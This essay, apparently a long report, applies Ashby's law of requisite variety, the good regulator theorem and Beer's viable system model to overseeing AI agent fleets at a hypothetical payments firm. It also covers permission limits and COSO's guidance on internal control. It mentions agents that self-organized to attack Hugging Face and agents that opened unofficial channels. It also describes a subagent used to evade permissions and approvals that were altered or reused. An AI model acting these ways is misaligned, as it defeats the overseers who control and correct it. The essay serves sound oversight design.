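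The formula follows the popular version of the law, which ignores that one response can work against many disturbances, so a firm using it may block a deployment that a simple spending limit would make safe. It also leaves the unit of measurement undefined. To get from eight responses to 64, a firm needs a gain of 8 if it counts responses, but a gain of 2 if it measures in bits.

A single figure for G also hides differences between the tools. A button that pauses forty agents lets a reviewer do more, while a summary gives the reviewer less to read and can pass on only the information it keeps. If the summary of a disputed charge leaves out the merchant's evidence, the reviewer can't respond to that evidence, however many summaries the software produces per hour. The safer measure is I(D;R) from the earlier test, which is how much information about the agents' faults ends up in the overseers'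 responses.

### Whether growing fleets must defeat human overseers

Telukunta and colleagues argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of agents grows combinatorially while human variety is fixed. They add that automated deployment worsens the problem, because the more easily a firm can launch agents, the sooner it has more than its overseers can handle.

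If each of 200 independent agents can be in one of eight conditions, the fleet can be in 8²⁰⁰ combinations of conditions, a number with 181 digits. But an overseer who has eight responses for each agent and can deal with the agents one at a time also has 8²⁰⁰ combinations of responses. Ashby makes the same point about a heated water bath that meets one of three disturbances (a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object) 400 times in a year. The year could unfold in 3⁴⁰⁰ ways, yet a machine with three responses can handle all of them.

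When tasks are separable like this, oversight work grows in proportion to the number of agents. If the payments company doubled its number of agents, it would need about twice as many reviewers to examine every action. The company may not be able to afford them, but having too few reviewers would then be a budget problem, and therefore still a managerial failure.

The argument is sound for a staff of fixed size. If the number of agents doubles, the same ten reviewers see half as large a share of the agents' actions. Ashby made a similar point about dictators, writing that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". But he added that a person can get around this constraint by building a machine that does the regulating from then on. A manager who sets a spending limit once, for example, has regulated every later payment in one respect. Almost all oversight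 in a modern firm relies on aids of this kind.

Overseers also don't need to match variety that doesn't affect what the firm cares about. An agent might word a refund letter in thousands of ways, and nearly all of them are fine. Telukunta and colleagues restrict H(A) to behaviour that needs regulating, but they then link its growth to the number of agents, tools and channels, and much of the variety those add may be harmless.

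Ashby thought large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of their disturbances rather than their size. In his view, a regulator of fixed capacity should look for constraints, meaning patterns that make the real variety smaller than it first appears. Agents that share a model and a prompt have many such patterns. This uniformity is risky because all 200 agents may misread a new type of receipt, but a single change to the prompt may then correct them all.

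Overseeing each agent separately fails when the outcome depends on a combination of actions. Suppose one agent updates a merchant's bank details after a convincing email, and another pays the merchant on time. Each action looks correct on its own, but the money goes to a thief because no reviewer sees both. This can happen even if coordination does not raise the agents' joint entropy, which is never more than the sum of their separate entropies and is lower than that sum when their behaviour is linked. Someone has to compare records across agents, as the Hugging Face incident showed, or the firm has to keep the agents apart so that separate oversight works again. The pessimistic claim is therefore most convincing for large fleets whose agents share tools, memory and messages.

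### Measuring variety in a real firm

Applying any of these conditions requires numbers, and those numbers depend on what the observer decides to count. Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, but only 1.6 bits if the Queen picks it from three submitted designs. Both answers are correct because variety is a property of a set of possibilities, not of the object.

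The measured variety of a refund decision also depends on how finely the company records it. If the company records only whether an agent paid, the decision has a variety of one bit. If it also records the amount in whole dollars from 0 to 50, the variety is 5.7 bits, and recording the wording of the letter could add hundreds more. A firm that had to show enough human variety before deploying its agents could therefore pass by sorting the agents' behaviour into broader categories. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls the law's applications to human institutions "more art than science", which seems fair on this point.

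Entropy also requires probabilities, which a firm can estimate from logs for common faults but not for faults that have never happened. Chin and colleagues point out that designers may not know in advance all the variety a system will meet, and that norms and beliefs can shift without their noticing, so capacity that is sufficient today may not be tomorrow. Entropy also doesn't account for stakes, so a $5 mistake and a $5 million mistake add equally to it if they are equally likely.

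Researchers have made such measurements in simpler settings. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) describes traffic lights that adjust themselves to the vehicles around them. Researchers compared the complexity of the lights with that of the traffic, using a measure based on Shannon information. The lights were at least as complex as the traffic at almost all densities, and their performance was furthest from the theoretical best at the densities where they were less complex. This is good evidence that the idea behind the law can predict where a controller will perform poorly. The method is harder to apply to a firm that wants its agents to settle disputes fairly, because the firm can't calculate the best possible result as a traffic engineer can, knowing which variables matter.

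Gershenson also notes, following the complexity researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam, that complexity depends on the scale of observation. For example, reviewers who can respond suitably to every individual refund may still have no suitable response to a slow rise in the monthly total.

A firm can still measure something narrower by listing the faults it cares about, planting examples of them among real cases, and recording which responses follow. If it reverses 70 of 100 planted payments to the wrong account, it has learned something about how much information gets through for that fault. It can repeat the test with the same list and definitions as the fleet grows, and see whether the figure falls. The result covers only the faults on the list, so it is more useful for tracking a trend than for proving that capacity is sufficient.

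### Whether overseers need a model of their agents

The law specifies how much information overseers need but not what they should know. The result now called the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), appears to fill this gap. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that readers disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

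The theorem concerns a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator's responses to one state sometimes lead to outcome x and sometimes to outcome y. Shifting its responses towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, which is impossible because the entropy is already at its minimum. So all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each state therefore gives a simpler regulator that is just as good.

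The regulator is a "model" in the sense that its response is a function of the system's state. A card that told reviewers to refund duplicate charges and ask for proof of delivery when goods had not arrived would be a model in this sense, though it does not explain why disputes arise. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an optimal regulator that is more complex than necessary need not be a model.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. His two main objections are that a regulator that copied its input would count as a model, however complicated the system, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Overseers of AI agents see far less than that. Later versions of the theorem relax the assumption of perfect observation, including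 Wentworth's own and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which also allows for chance in the outcomes.

Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in stages, so that it has to remember some of it. It must store no more information than it needs. And later information must be able to raise enough different problems that any difference in the regulator's beliefs about the system would matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, given what it has seen.

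A reviewer at the payments company who studies an agent this month may have to decide next month whether to raise its refund limit, move it to fraud cases or believe its account of a failed payout. Notes that support all three decisions have to describe the agent quite fully. A fixed rule that blocks refunds above $50 deals with one problem and needs no such description.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a good regulator as one that, from at least some starting points, keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range indefinitely. It proves that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's way of describing the regulator. The theorem accounts for simple robots that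 do their jobs with no apparent model, but it gives a firm no reason to think that its overseers must have a detailed one.

Writers on agent oversight tend to take the title of the 1970 paper literally. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem when they say that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. Telukunta and colleagues use it to argue that supervisors should work from structured descriptions of what agents intend, how they normally behave and how far they have departed from that behavior, rather than raw logs. This advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

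The information condition better supports the claim that overseers need a model of the agents, because overseers have to distinguish between situations that call for different responses. When the payments agents hold back more refunds during a wave of fraud, overseers can't tell from the log alone whether to correct them. They need to predict whether the agents will hold back fewer refunds once the fraud ends, which takes a working model in the ordinary sense of the word.

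Such a model also goes out of date. Conant and Ashby note that when a system's statistics change, the best regulator must change too. In Chen's experiment, a reviewer who had learned GLM-5.1's habits would have trusted it too much once a different model began writing its summaries.

Overseers who lack a working model can still rely on responses that work whatever the cause, such as spending limits, reversals and pauses. They can also search by trial and error, which Ashby preferred to call "hunt and stick". The regulator keeps changing something while the outcome is bad and stops when it becomes acceptable. Staff might rewrite the agents' prompt several times until the refund rate returns to normal, without finding out why it rose. This is reasonable when a failed attempt does little harm and the result shows up quickly. It works poorly for payments to the wrong account that are only discovered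 at the end of the year. The search also stops at the first prompt that seems to work, so staff who watch only the refund rate could settle on one that makes the agents refuse honest customers as often as dishonest ones.

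## The viable system model applied to a firm of agents

Ashby's law determines the total amount of information about agents' faults that the responses of a firm's overseers must carry, but not who should hold that information or how it should travel. Stafford Beer worked on this problem for about thirty years, first in the steel industry and later as a consultant, and his answer was the viable system model.

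Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, calls a system viable if it can exist independently. He argues that five functions are necessary and sufficient for this in any organism or organization. He found them by comparing how nervous systems and firms regulate themselves, and he admits that dividing the work differently might have produced a different number. In his appendix to *Diagnosing the System* (1985), Beer warns readers not to treat his diagrams of these functions as an organization chart, because senior managers all have some part in three of them (Systems 3, 4 and 5).

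### The five functions and their channels

System 1 consists of the operational units, which do the work the firm exists to do and each have their own local management. The payments company has three: a disputes team that also issues refunds, a payouts team that pays merchants, and a fraud team that freezes accounts. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972, second edition 1981), Beer explains that a unit has to respond to instructions from above, direct demands from the outside world and the needs of other units. Higher management sends the unit instructions and resources, and receives measures of its performance. Beer wanted very little information to go up, so each unit compares its results with their usual statistical range and reports only significant changes.

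He also distrusted cost and profit as measures, because a manager can improve both by using up resources the firm will need later. He proposed three levels of achievement instead. Actuality is what a unit achieves now. Capability is what it could achieve now with the same resources if it really worked at it. Potentiality is what it could achieve by developing its resources and removing constraints.

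Suppose the disputes team correctly settles 800 disputes a day (its actuality), could settle 1,000 (its capability), and could reach 1,250 with investment (its potentiality). Productivity is actuality divided by capability, or 0.8. Latency is capability divided by potentiality, also 0.8. Performance is the product of the two, 0.64. The company then dismisses its experienced human investigators. Capability falls to 900, but the agents still settle 800 disputes a day. Productivity rises to 0.89, which looks like progress, while performance stays at 0.64. Only latency gets worse, falling to 0.72, because the company has lost people it will want when the agents go wrong.

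System 2 coordinates units so that they don't disrupt one another while doing their jobs. Beer's appendix restricts it to damping oscillation, the repeated swings that follow when units over-correct. It sends quick, automatic notices of changes but gives no orders. For example, when the fraud team lowers its threshold for freezing accounts, the disputes and payouts teams get a message. Without these notices, each unit guesses what the others are doing and protects itself.

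System 3 is day-to-day control of the firm as a whole. The people who run it allocate budgets, agents and permissions, hold the units to account, and look for gains that no unit would find alone. If nobody does this, each unit pursues its own target. For instance, the disputes team might refund generously to close cases quickly and leave the merchants to bear the cost.

Reports from the units and notices from System 2 both depend on models of standard behaviour, so they pick up only the kinds of departure that somebody anticipated. Beer therefore added System 3*, a channel that gives System 3 direct access to operations. He describes its use as sporadic and high in variety, meaning that checks are occasional but detailed, and he names audit as a typical example. At the payments company, the channel would carry original evidence such as merchants' documents and bank records. Without it, managers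 cannot find out whether the other reports are true.

The algedonic alarm, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, needs its own path to the top because a good System 3 deals with trouble itself. Beer points out that System 3's reports describe how well it is keeping operations stable, so a single alarming event can get lost in them. If a thief took $2 million from the payouts team, managers might cover the loss from reserves and report a normal week. An alarm triggered by statistical criteria set in advance would still reach the directors.

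System 4 monitors conditions outside the firm and anticipates changes. For the payments company, that means watching for new kinds of fraud, changes in consumer law and new versions of the base model its agents run on. System 4 combines this information with System 3's account of the firm's internal operations and passes the result to the directors. Beer believed that people who prepare information in this way share in command, because top managers act on the facts as presented to them. He mentions a junior clerk whose layout of a table unknowingly made his manager's decision. An agent that writes the directors' weekly briefing has the same influence.

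System 5 sets the firm's identity and the policy that the systems below it follow. It also settles conflicts between the present needs of System 3 and the future needs of System 4 when those two systems cannot resolve them. Without System 5, the payments company might keep refund rules that suited last year's fraud, or rewrite them every month.

Systems 3 and 5 can merge when System 4 is missing. Beer notes that directors have usually come up through operations, so with nothing to draw their attention outward, they get absorbed in the first operational problem they understand and stay there. He compares such a firm to a cat without its higher brain, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan. A director who spends every evening rewriting the refund agents' prompt is in roughly the same position as the directors Beer describes.

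Beer also set conditions for the channels. Each must be able to carry information faster than the sender produces it. Whatever translates the information at a boundary, such as a summary, must have at least as much variety as the channel, and the exchange must continue without gaps or delays. Extra capacity in one place does not make up for a shortage in another. Beer's example is psychiatry, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. A firm whose AI monitor can distinguish 500 kinds of misconduct has the same problem if its only response is to pause the agent.

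### Units inside units

Beer's recursion theorem holds that every viable system contains, and is contained in, another viable system. Each unit of System 1 therefore needs its own version of all five functions. In the disputes team, a shared queue stops two agents from taking the same case (System 2), and a team manager divides up the work (System 3) and sometimes opens a case file unannounced (System 3*). Somebody also has to watch for new types of complaint (System 4) and interpret the refund policy for the team (System 5).

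This structure keeps most problems away from the directors, who can treat the disputes team as a black box and monitor its inputs and outputs while the team handles the variety inside it. Describing the structure takes work, though. Beer's example of a corporation with six divisions of six companies each needs 43 charts across three levels. He advises modelling only a difficult unit or a typical one where that is enough.

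Beer thought viable systems were nested indefinitely in both directions, down to cells and molecules. But a single AI agent is a poor candidate for a viable system. It gets its purpose from a prompt, and the experiments on compaction showed that it can lose track of the limits on its authority halfway through a job. The smallest unit that could plausibly be viable is a team of agents that includes some people.

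A firm may not want its agents to go even that far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had built much of a viable system, with working versions of Systems 1, 2 and 3. OpenAI would have been safer if those agents had been worse at organizing themselves. Beer wanted units that could exist independently because he assumed that the people in them broadly belonged to the firm. A firm of agents has good reason to depart from the theorem and keep each team's policy, audit and alarm outside the team's control.

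### Dividing the functions between people and agents

In *FIELD STATION as a viable system*, Belshaw maps a two-person consultancy and its use of AI onto Beer's functions. For each function, Belshaw asks whether AI makes the firm better at noticing, deciding and acting, or merely gives it more output to inspect. The table below adapts this approach to the payments company.

| Function | At the payments company | Work agents can do | What people keep |
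|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Disputes, payouts, fraud | Handle cases | Unusual cases and responsibility for each team |
| System 2 | Notices between teams | Send notices and adjust to them | Rules on which team gives way |
| System 3 | Budgets and permissions | Forecast workloads, propose changes | Approval of the changes |
| System 3* | Direct checks of cases | Compare reports with original records | Choice of checks and some of the reading |
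| Alarm | Signals of serious loss | Send the signal | Receiving it and deciding what to do |
| System 4 | Fraud, law, new models | Gather and compare information | Judging what counts as evidence |
| System 5 | Refund policy and its purpose | Look for weaknesses in a draft policy | The decision, and answering for it |

People keep System 5, even if an agent could write a better refund policy, because somebody has to answer to customers and regulators. The firm also needs a standard for measuring drift, and it loses that standard if the agents can change it.

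Using one base model for several functions weakens the checks between them. Suppose the disputes agents accept one in ten forged receipts, and an auditing agent also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in a hundred gets past both checks. If they all run on the same model and misread the same receipts, one in ten gets past both and the audit adds nothing. Belshaw reaches the same conclusion about a model that does the work, audits it and scans the outside world, and proposes that an audit channel share neither a model nor instructions with what it audits.

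Two agents from different makers will accept the same forgeries if their instructions contain the same faulty definition of a valid receipt. Their training material may also overlap, so a firm can't assume that different models are independent. It can test this by planting known forgeries and counting how many get past both. Sharing a model is less of a problem in System 2, where it helps if every team reads a notice the same way.

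### How much freedom to give each team

Beer begins his case for local autonomy by arguing that a firm would soon come to a halt if its senior managers had to think about every small decision. Even if the payments company could hire enough reviewers to examine every action, customers would still have to wait for the reviews.

Local staff also know things that the centre learns late or never. In one case Beer studied, a department's productivity fell when stock built up in another department twenty miles away. The effect appeared within an eight-hour shift, although a team of scientists needed at least three days to measure it. In many such cases foremen were keeping each other informed by telephone or over tea. Beer had seen managers ban this contact because it bypassed central authority, and he thought they did not understand how their own firm worked.

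A unit that is autonomous in this sense must still follow policy and avoid harming other units, and the corporation may restrict it or close it down.

This argument is weaker for AI agents than for foremen. Beer's local managers had years of experience and answered for their results. An agent relies on its training and context, and a firm can't discipline it as it would a manager. Foremen also made different mistakes from one another, while 200 copies of a model can make the same mistake in an afternoon. These are good reasons for central limits on what agents may do. But limits written in advance cover only what their writers foresaw, a defect Beer found in all routine controls. For example, a central rule against refunds without a receipt would deny refunds to honest customers when a large merchant's receipt system broke down.

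The sensible compromise is to let a team's freedom depend on how much harm a decision could do and how easily the firm could reverse it. The disputes team could be allowed to choose its own methods of investigation and write its own letters, but not to change bank details or its own refund limit. Beer described firms that centralised everything, found that it didn't work, then decentralised everything and found that this didn't work either. He thought any solution would need common sense. A firm that can change its agents' permissions in minutes can adjust in smaller steps, but it could also swing back and forth much faster.

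Unofficial contact also needs different treatment. Beer worried that automation would cut it off, because computers do not spontaneously start "shouting to each other across the void" as people do. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did start communicating on their own, through a software store. A firm therefore has good reason to close unofficial channels between agents, and Beer accepted that cutting such links does no harm if analysts first understand what they carry. If the payments teams use a shared notes file to warn each other about broken systems, the company should provide an official way to send those warnings before it deletes the file.

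Opposing controls can also restrain a team without directing each step. One centre in the brain speeds up the heart and another slows it down, and Beer thought that firms often need a similar pair, even though textbooks recommend a single boss. Either control alone tends towards excess. The payments company had only one of the two. It gave an instruction to settle disputes quickly but made nobody responsible for resisting bad claims, so it drifted towards granting doubtful refunds.

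### Strong operations without coordination

*Brain of the Firm* describes a company with no System 2. One division supplies a material to four others. When its output falls, its managers may be too proud, optimistic or forgetful to tell anyone. The other divisions find out by rumour and start hoarding stock. This alarms the finance department, which intervenes. Everyone then invents rules that are supposed to be fair, and before long they are "playing poker with the situation".

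Agents can end up in a similar state without pride or suspicion. Suppose the payments company's three teams all draw on one cash reserve, and each has instructions to keep the reserve at its target. Every morning each team reads the balance and holds back or releases enough money to close the whole gap. On Monday the reserve is $100,000 short. Each team holds back $100,000, so by Tuesday the reserve is $200,000 over. Each then releases $200,000, which leaves it $400,000 short on Wednesday, and the same response leaves it $800,000 over on Thursday.

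With n teams that each correct the whole gap,

tomorrow's gap = (1 − n) × today's gap

One team would close the gap in a day. Two teams would alternate indefinitely between a shortage and a surplus of the same size, and three would double the error every day. Making the teams faster or more accurate would not help, because each team already calculates correctly.

A manager could recognise this fault when results swing from one side of the target to the other, each team's records look faultless, and System 3 spends its time on emergencies. More auditing would find nothing wrong in any one team. The remedy is a rule that each team corrects a third of the gap, or a notice telling the others that one team has already dealt with it. Beer's version of the notice was a statistical message sent simultaneously to the unit's own managers, the other units and the centre. He wrote that most of the successful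 Systems 2 he had seen were unofficial, so a firm that replaces the people who ran them risks losing those systems too.

### A control function that hears only from its agents

In the second faulty firm, coordination works well, and the disputes agents write a clear report for managers every morning. It gives the number of cases they closed, the average time they took and the number of refunds above $50. Over three months, the share of doubtful claims that the agents approve without opening the merchant's evidence rises from 10% to 60%. Cases close faster and no refund exceeds the limit, so every figure in the report stays the same or improves.

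The agents may be honest, but the report has no line for evidence they didn't open because nobody thought to include one. More frequent reports would have the same gap, and a second agent summarising them couldn't fill it.

A System 3* check would find the change quickly. A manager who opened 50 doubtful claims and looked in the access log to see whether the agent had read the evidence would find, on average, 30 unread files, up from 5 before the change. The check works because the manager asks a new question and uses a record the agents didn't write.

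A firm can look for this weakness before anything goes wrong by tracing each figure its managers rely on to its source. If all the figures come from the agents' own reports of their work, the firm has no System 3*, even if the department that reads those reports is called "audit".

### How well the evidence supports the model

Most of the support for the model comes from case studies by people who use it. Beer lists applications in steel, insurance, health and government, the largest in Chile from 1971 to 1973. However, he describes these as paid consultancy and does not claim that all of them succeeded. Schwaninger's *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) concludes that case studies and a large-scale empirical study together justify high confidence in the model.

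Schwaninger had published a study of that kind with Scheef two years earlier, *A Test of the Viable System Model* (2016). They collected 349 questionnaires, mostly from senior managers, at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and used 261 of them. Forty questions measured how well developed Beer's functions were in each firm. They could not observe which firms would survive, so they used organizational culture as a stand-in for viability. Respondents placed their firm between pairs of opposites such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, or modest and arrogant.

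The table gives the association between each function and culture after controlling for the other functions and the firm's age and size. A positive number means that firms with a better developed function tended to have a healthier culture by this measure.

| Function | All 261 firms | 181 firms with 50 or more staff | 80 smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| System 2 | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
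| System 3, including 3* | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| System 4 | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
| System 5 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

Four of the five functions were associated with a better culture, as Beer's theory predicts, although in smaller firms the association for System 4 was too weak to distinguish from chance. The exception was System 3, whose association was clearly negative in smaller firms. On its own, System 3 correlated with a better culture (about 0.4), but it also correlated positively with Systems 2, 4 and 5, and it had no positive association with culture once the analysis included them. Together with age and size, the functions accounted for about 49% of the variation in culture.

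This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use the model for oversight, because the survey did not support the functions that matter most for catching drift. The questions about System 3 covered regular checks on goals, financial reports and alarm thresholds. Schwaninger and Scheef also had to merge System 3* into System 3 because they could not distinguish the two in their data. The survey therefore offers no separate evidence on spot checks or alarms.

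The rest of the evidence is also too weak to justify the researchers' claim that the study "strongly corroborates" the model. The same person rated both the functions and the culture, so a manager who thought well of the firm would probably have scored both highly. Three financial indicators gave inconclusive results. Every firm in the survey was still in business, so the study could not compare survivors with failures. A correlation also cannot show that a function is necessary, and by the study's own scoring, the average firm was operating with fewer than one strongly developed function out of five.

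Two earlier doctoral theses, which Schwaninger and Scheef summarise, also failed to refute the model. One found that System 4 helped start-ups, though its results were mixed. The other linked Beer's functions to the long-term survival of professional networks at Siemens. Schwaninger and Scheef say they know of no published case in which applying the model failed. Management projects often fail, so the lack of published failures probably reflects what consultants choose to publish more than how well the model works.

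### Criticisms and replies

Critics complain that it is unclear how the model maps onto a real firm. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about whether a fraud team's weekly meeting belongs to System 2 or System 3. Beer accepted that there is no correct interpretation, only more and less useful ones, but he thought some were wrong because they destroyed the model's power to explain viability. He expected most of these mistakes to involve System 2 and System 3*. This is a fair defence of the model as a tool for finding problems, but it is less convincing for a theory that claims to give necessary and sufficient conditions for viability, because people can't test those conditions until they agree on what counts as meeting them.

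Berrisford (2019), in *Graham Berrisford on Beer and Ashby*, goes further and calls Beer's comparison between the nervous system and business management seemingly pseudo-scientific. On this view, the model works because experienced consultants use it. Beer replied to earlier critics that he had gone beyond analogy by describing both the brain and the firm formally, looking for relationships that held in both, and then testing them on further systems. That procedure could produce good hypotheses, but it does not separate the model's contribution from the consultant's. Researchers could separate the two by asking similar consultants to diagnose the same firm, with only half of them using the model.

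Others object that the model neglects power and conflict. *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach* (Espinosa, 2025) reviews the systems theorist M.C. Jackson's criticism that the model assumes a shared purpose and cannot deal with individual, social and political issues. Espinosa replies that Jackson has become more supportive, and defends the model as a means of emancipation. Swann acknowledges in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics* that critics find cybernetics technocratic, but argues that Beer's work can help people organize without hierarchy.

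Beer answered that the model exposes conflicts over purpose but doesn't create them. When he explained it to Salvador Allende, Chile's president, Beer assumed that System 5 was the president, but Allende told him it was the people. The story shows that the model leaves room for the question of who decides but gives no method for settling that question. At the payments company, customers want generous refund rules, merchants want strict ones and the owners want low costs. The standard for measuring drift, "what the firm wants", is the outcome of that conflict, and an oversight system can enforce that outcome very efficiently even if it is unfair.

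The model is also hard to refute. If a firm fails, an analyst can nearly always find a fault in one of the five broad functions. If it thrives with no visible System 2, the analyst can say it has an unofficial one. Beer agreed that nobody can prove a model and that it must be open to falsification. Schwaninger and Scheef designed their survey to try to falsify the model. But when System 3 failed the test, they suggested that central management had taken new forms that their questions missed, and concluded that the model had survived. They may be right about the questions, but a test can refute a theory only if its supporters decide beforehand which results would count against it.

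### Recent applications to AI agents

Belshaw's account is the recent application most relevant to oversight, since it assigns AI particular work within a firm and draws a rule about independent audit from the model. Belshaw came to see that an alarm line matters no less in a business of two people, because it lacks the layers of managers who notice trouble in a large company. A firm that replaces its middle managers with agents loses those layers too. However, the account describes a design for a firm still setting itself up and reports no results.

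Other papers use the model only as an analogy. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) proposes training and testing agents in a video game about building automated factories. It uses Beer's model to explain why an agent must balance efficient production now (System 3) against preparation for change (System 4). The paper is about what agents should be able to do, and does not test any way of overseeing them. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) includes the model in a discussion of how to define artificial general intelligence rather than how to run a firm.

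Researchers could test the model far more directly on agents than Beer could on companies. They could run the same simulated firm many times, remove one function at a time, and see whether the predicted failure follows, such as swings without System 2 or unnoticed drift without System 3*. The closest existing evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who found that the structure of a simulated consultancy mattered little. That is mildly discouraging for Beer's approach, but they did not test his functions.

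## Internal controls on what agents may do

Limits on permissions and spending make some of an agent's mistakes impossible, so nobody has to notice or correct them. Suppose a payments agent could send any whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 to any of a million bank accounts. Each payment would have a variety of about 33 bits. If the payment software accepted only refunds of up to $50 to the card the customer used, it would attenuate the variety to less than 6 bits before the agent acted.

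Accountants call such limits preventive controls. Internal control also includes checks that find an error soon afterwards, such as comparing the company's records with its bank's. Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. For example, a customer who is owed $60 has to wait for a person.

### Permissions, spending limits and identities

A narrow permission gives an agent only the access it needs for its current job. The dispute agents need to read merchants' evidence and issue refunds, but they don't need to change bank details. Their weekend access to those details lingered because it didn't end automatically on Sunday night. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a similar scheme drafted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which an agent declares what it intends to do and gets access for that purpose and a limited time.

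A $50 limit restricts each refund but not the total. An agent could refund $500 in ten $50 payments, and if all 20,000 daily actions were $50 refunds, the company would lose $1 million in a day. It therefore also needs limits on total refunds for each customer, each agent and the whole team.

Each agent also needs its own login and credentials. If all 200 agents share one account, the company can't withdraw one agent's access without stopping the rest. The payment software also can't prevent an agent from approving a payment it prepared, because it can't tell the agents apart.

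Standards for agent identity are unfinished. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to ask industry and government how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). NIST received over 600 formal responses and was presenting its next steps in November (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

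Firms need a separate rule for subagents, which are agents started by other agents. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, lets an agent grant permissions to its subagents but never to itself. A firm also has to stop an agent from granting permissions it doesn't hold. Otherwise the agent could start a subagent to do what it may not do itself.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

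Writing a limit into an agent's instructions does not enforce it. Jing gave three language models a standing instruction to require approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 requests five times each. They allowed 78% of the dangerous operations. One model treated a plain request to carry out the action as sufficient approval.

Jing put separate software between the agent and the computer to check each action before running it. In a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no checks and 7.7% with all of them. The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from confining the agent to a restricted part of the computer, not from judging its requests better. These figures come partly from a model of how the confinement behaves, but a test of 66 cases on the real system gave a similar rate.

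The full system also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. At that rate the payments company would block about 2,200 legitimate actions a day, nearly four times as many as its ten reviewers can examine.

Tests of Jing's early versions exposed two faults that nobody had found by reviewing the design. An agent could change an action after getting approval for it, or use the same approval twice. At the payments company, an approval should therefore specify the exact payee and amount, and the software should accept it only once.

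*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) applies the same principle to financial transactions. The model can only propose a payment, and separate software decides whether the agent has the authority to make it. The paper presents this as a first line of defence that does not replace compliance monitoring or internal audit. A record of an approved payment can't show, for example, that the approver understood the decision.

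### COSO's framework and its guidance on generative AI

The best-known framework for internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives set up in 1985. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* explains how to apply each of the five components of its 2013 framework to AI. COSO published it on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*.

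The control environment covers responsibility and standards of conduct. Every AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it, and the board should be able to see how the firm uses AI and what risks this creates. Risk assessment identifies what could stop the firm from meeting its objectives. COSO advises firms to first decide whether they need generative AI, because a program with fixed rules may be more reliable.

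Control activities are the limits, approvals and checks. Information and communication includes recording the prompts, outputs and model versions that people need to understand a result. Monitoring activities test whether the other components still work as models and data change.

COSO then divides AI use into eight capability types by what the AI does, because product names change too quickly to be a useful guide. The table applies these types to the payments company.

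| Capability type | At the payments company | A control that COSO lists |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | Reading amounts from receipts | Human review when confidence is low |
| Transforming data | Putting merchants' records into one format | Automated tests of every conversion rule |
| Processing transactions | Matching refunds to bank records | A tested confidence threshold for automatic posting |
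| Running workflows | Taking a dispute from complaint to refund | Simulating changes before they go live |
| Judging and forecasting | Predicting next month's fraud losses | Sources for all important outputs |
| Monitoring activity | Looking for unusual refunds | Dual control over changes to detection rules |
| Retrieving and summarising | Summarising new consumer law | Checks that sources are up to date |
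| Working with people | Drafting letters with staff | Verification before use in official records |

COSO wants firms to treat the outputs of all eight types as "claims requiring validation". If an agent reports that a merchant never delivered the goods, a person or a system should check the delivery record before the firm acts on the report. The amount of human checking should match the risk.

For financial reporting, COSO distinguishes relying on AI from merely using it. A manager relies on the AI when they approve an accounting entry after seeing only the AI's match between the entry and its supporting documents, but not when they repeat the match themselves, for every item or a sample. Relying on the AI requires stronger evidence, including the prompt and model version, the reasons for choosing a sample, and how staff resolved exceptions. The distinction is useful because a human signature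 can hide that nobody looked at the original documents.

### What COSO asks of agents that run workflows

The workflow type covers agents that carry out tasks in several steps. COSO's example is an agent that collects accounting data, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks, refers exceptions to people and assembles the results for review. The main risks COSO lists are applying policy wrongly, changing the workflow without approval, giving no clear reason for priorities, and routing work in a way that breaks segregation of duties.

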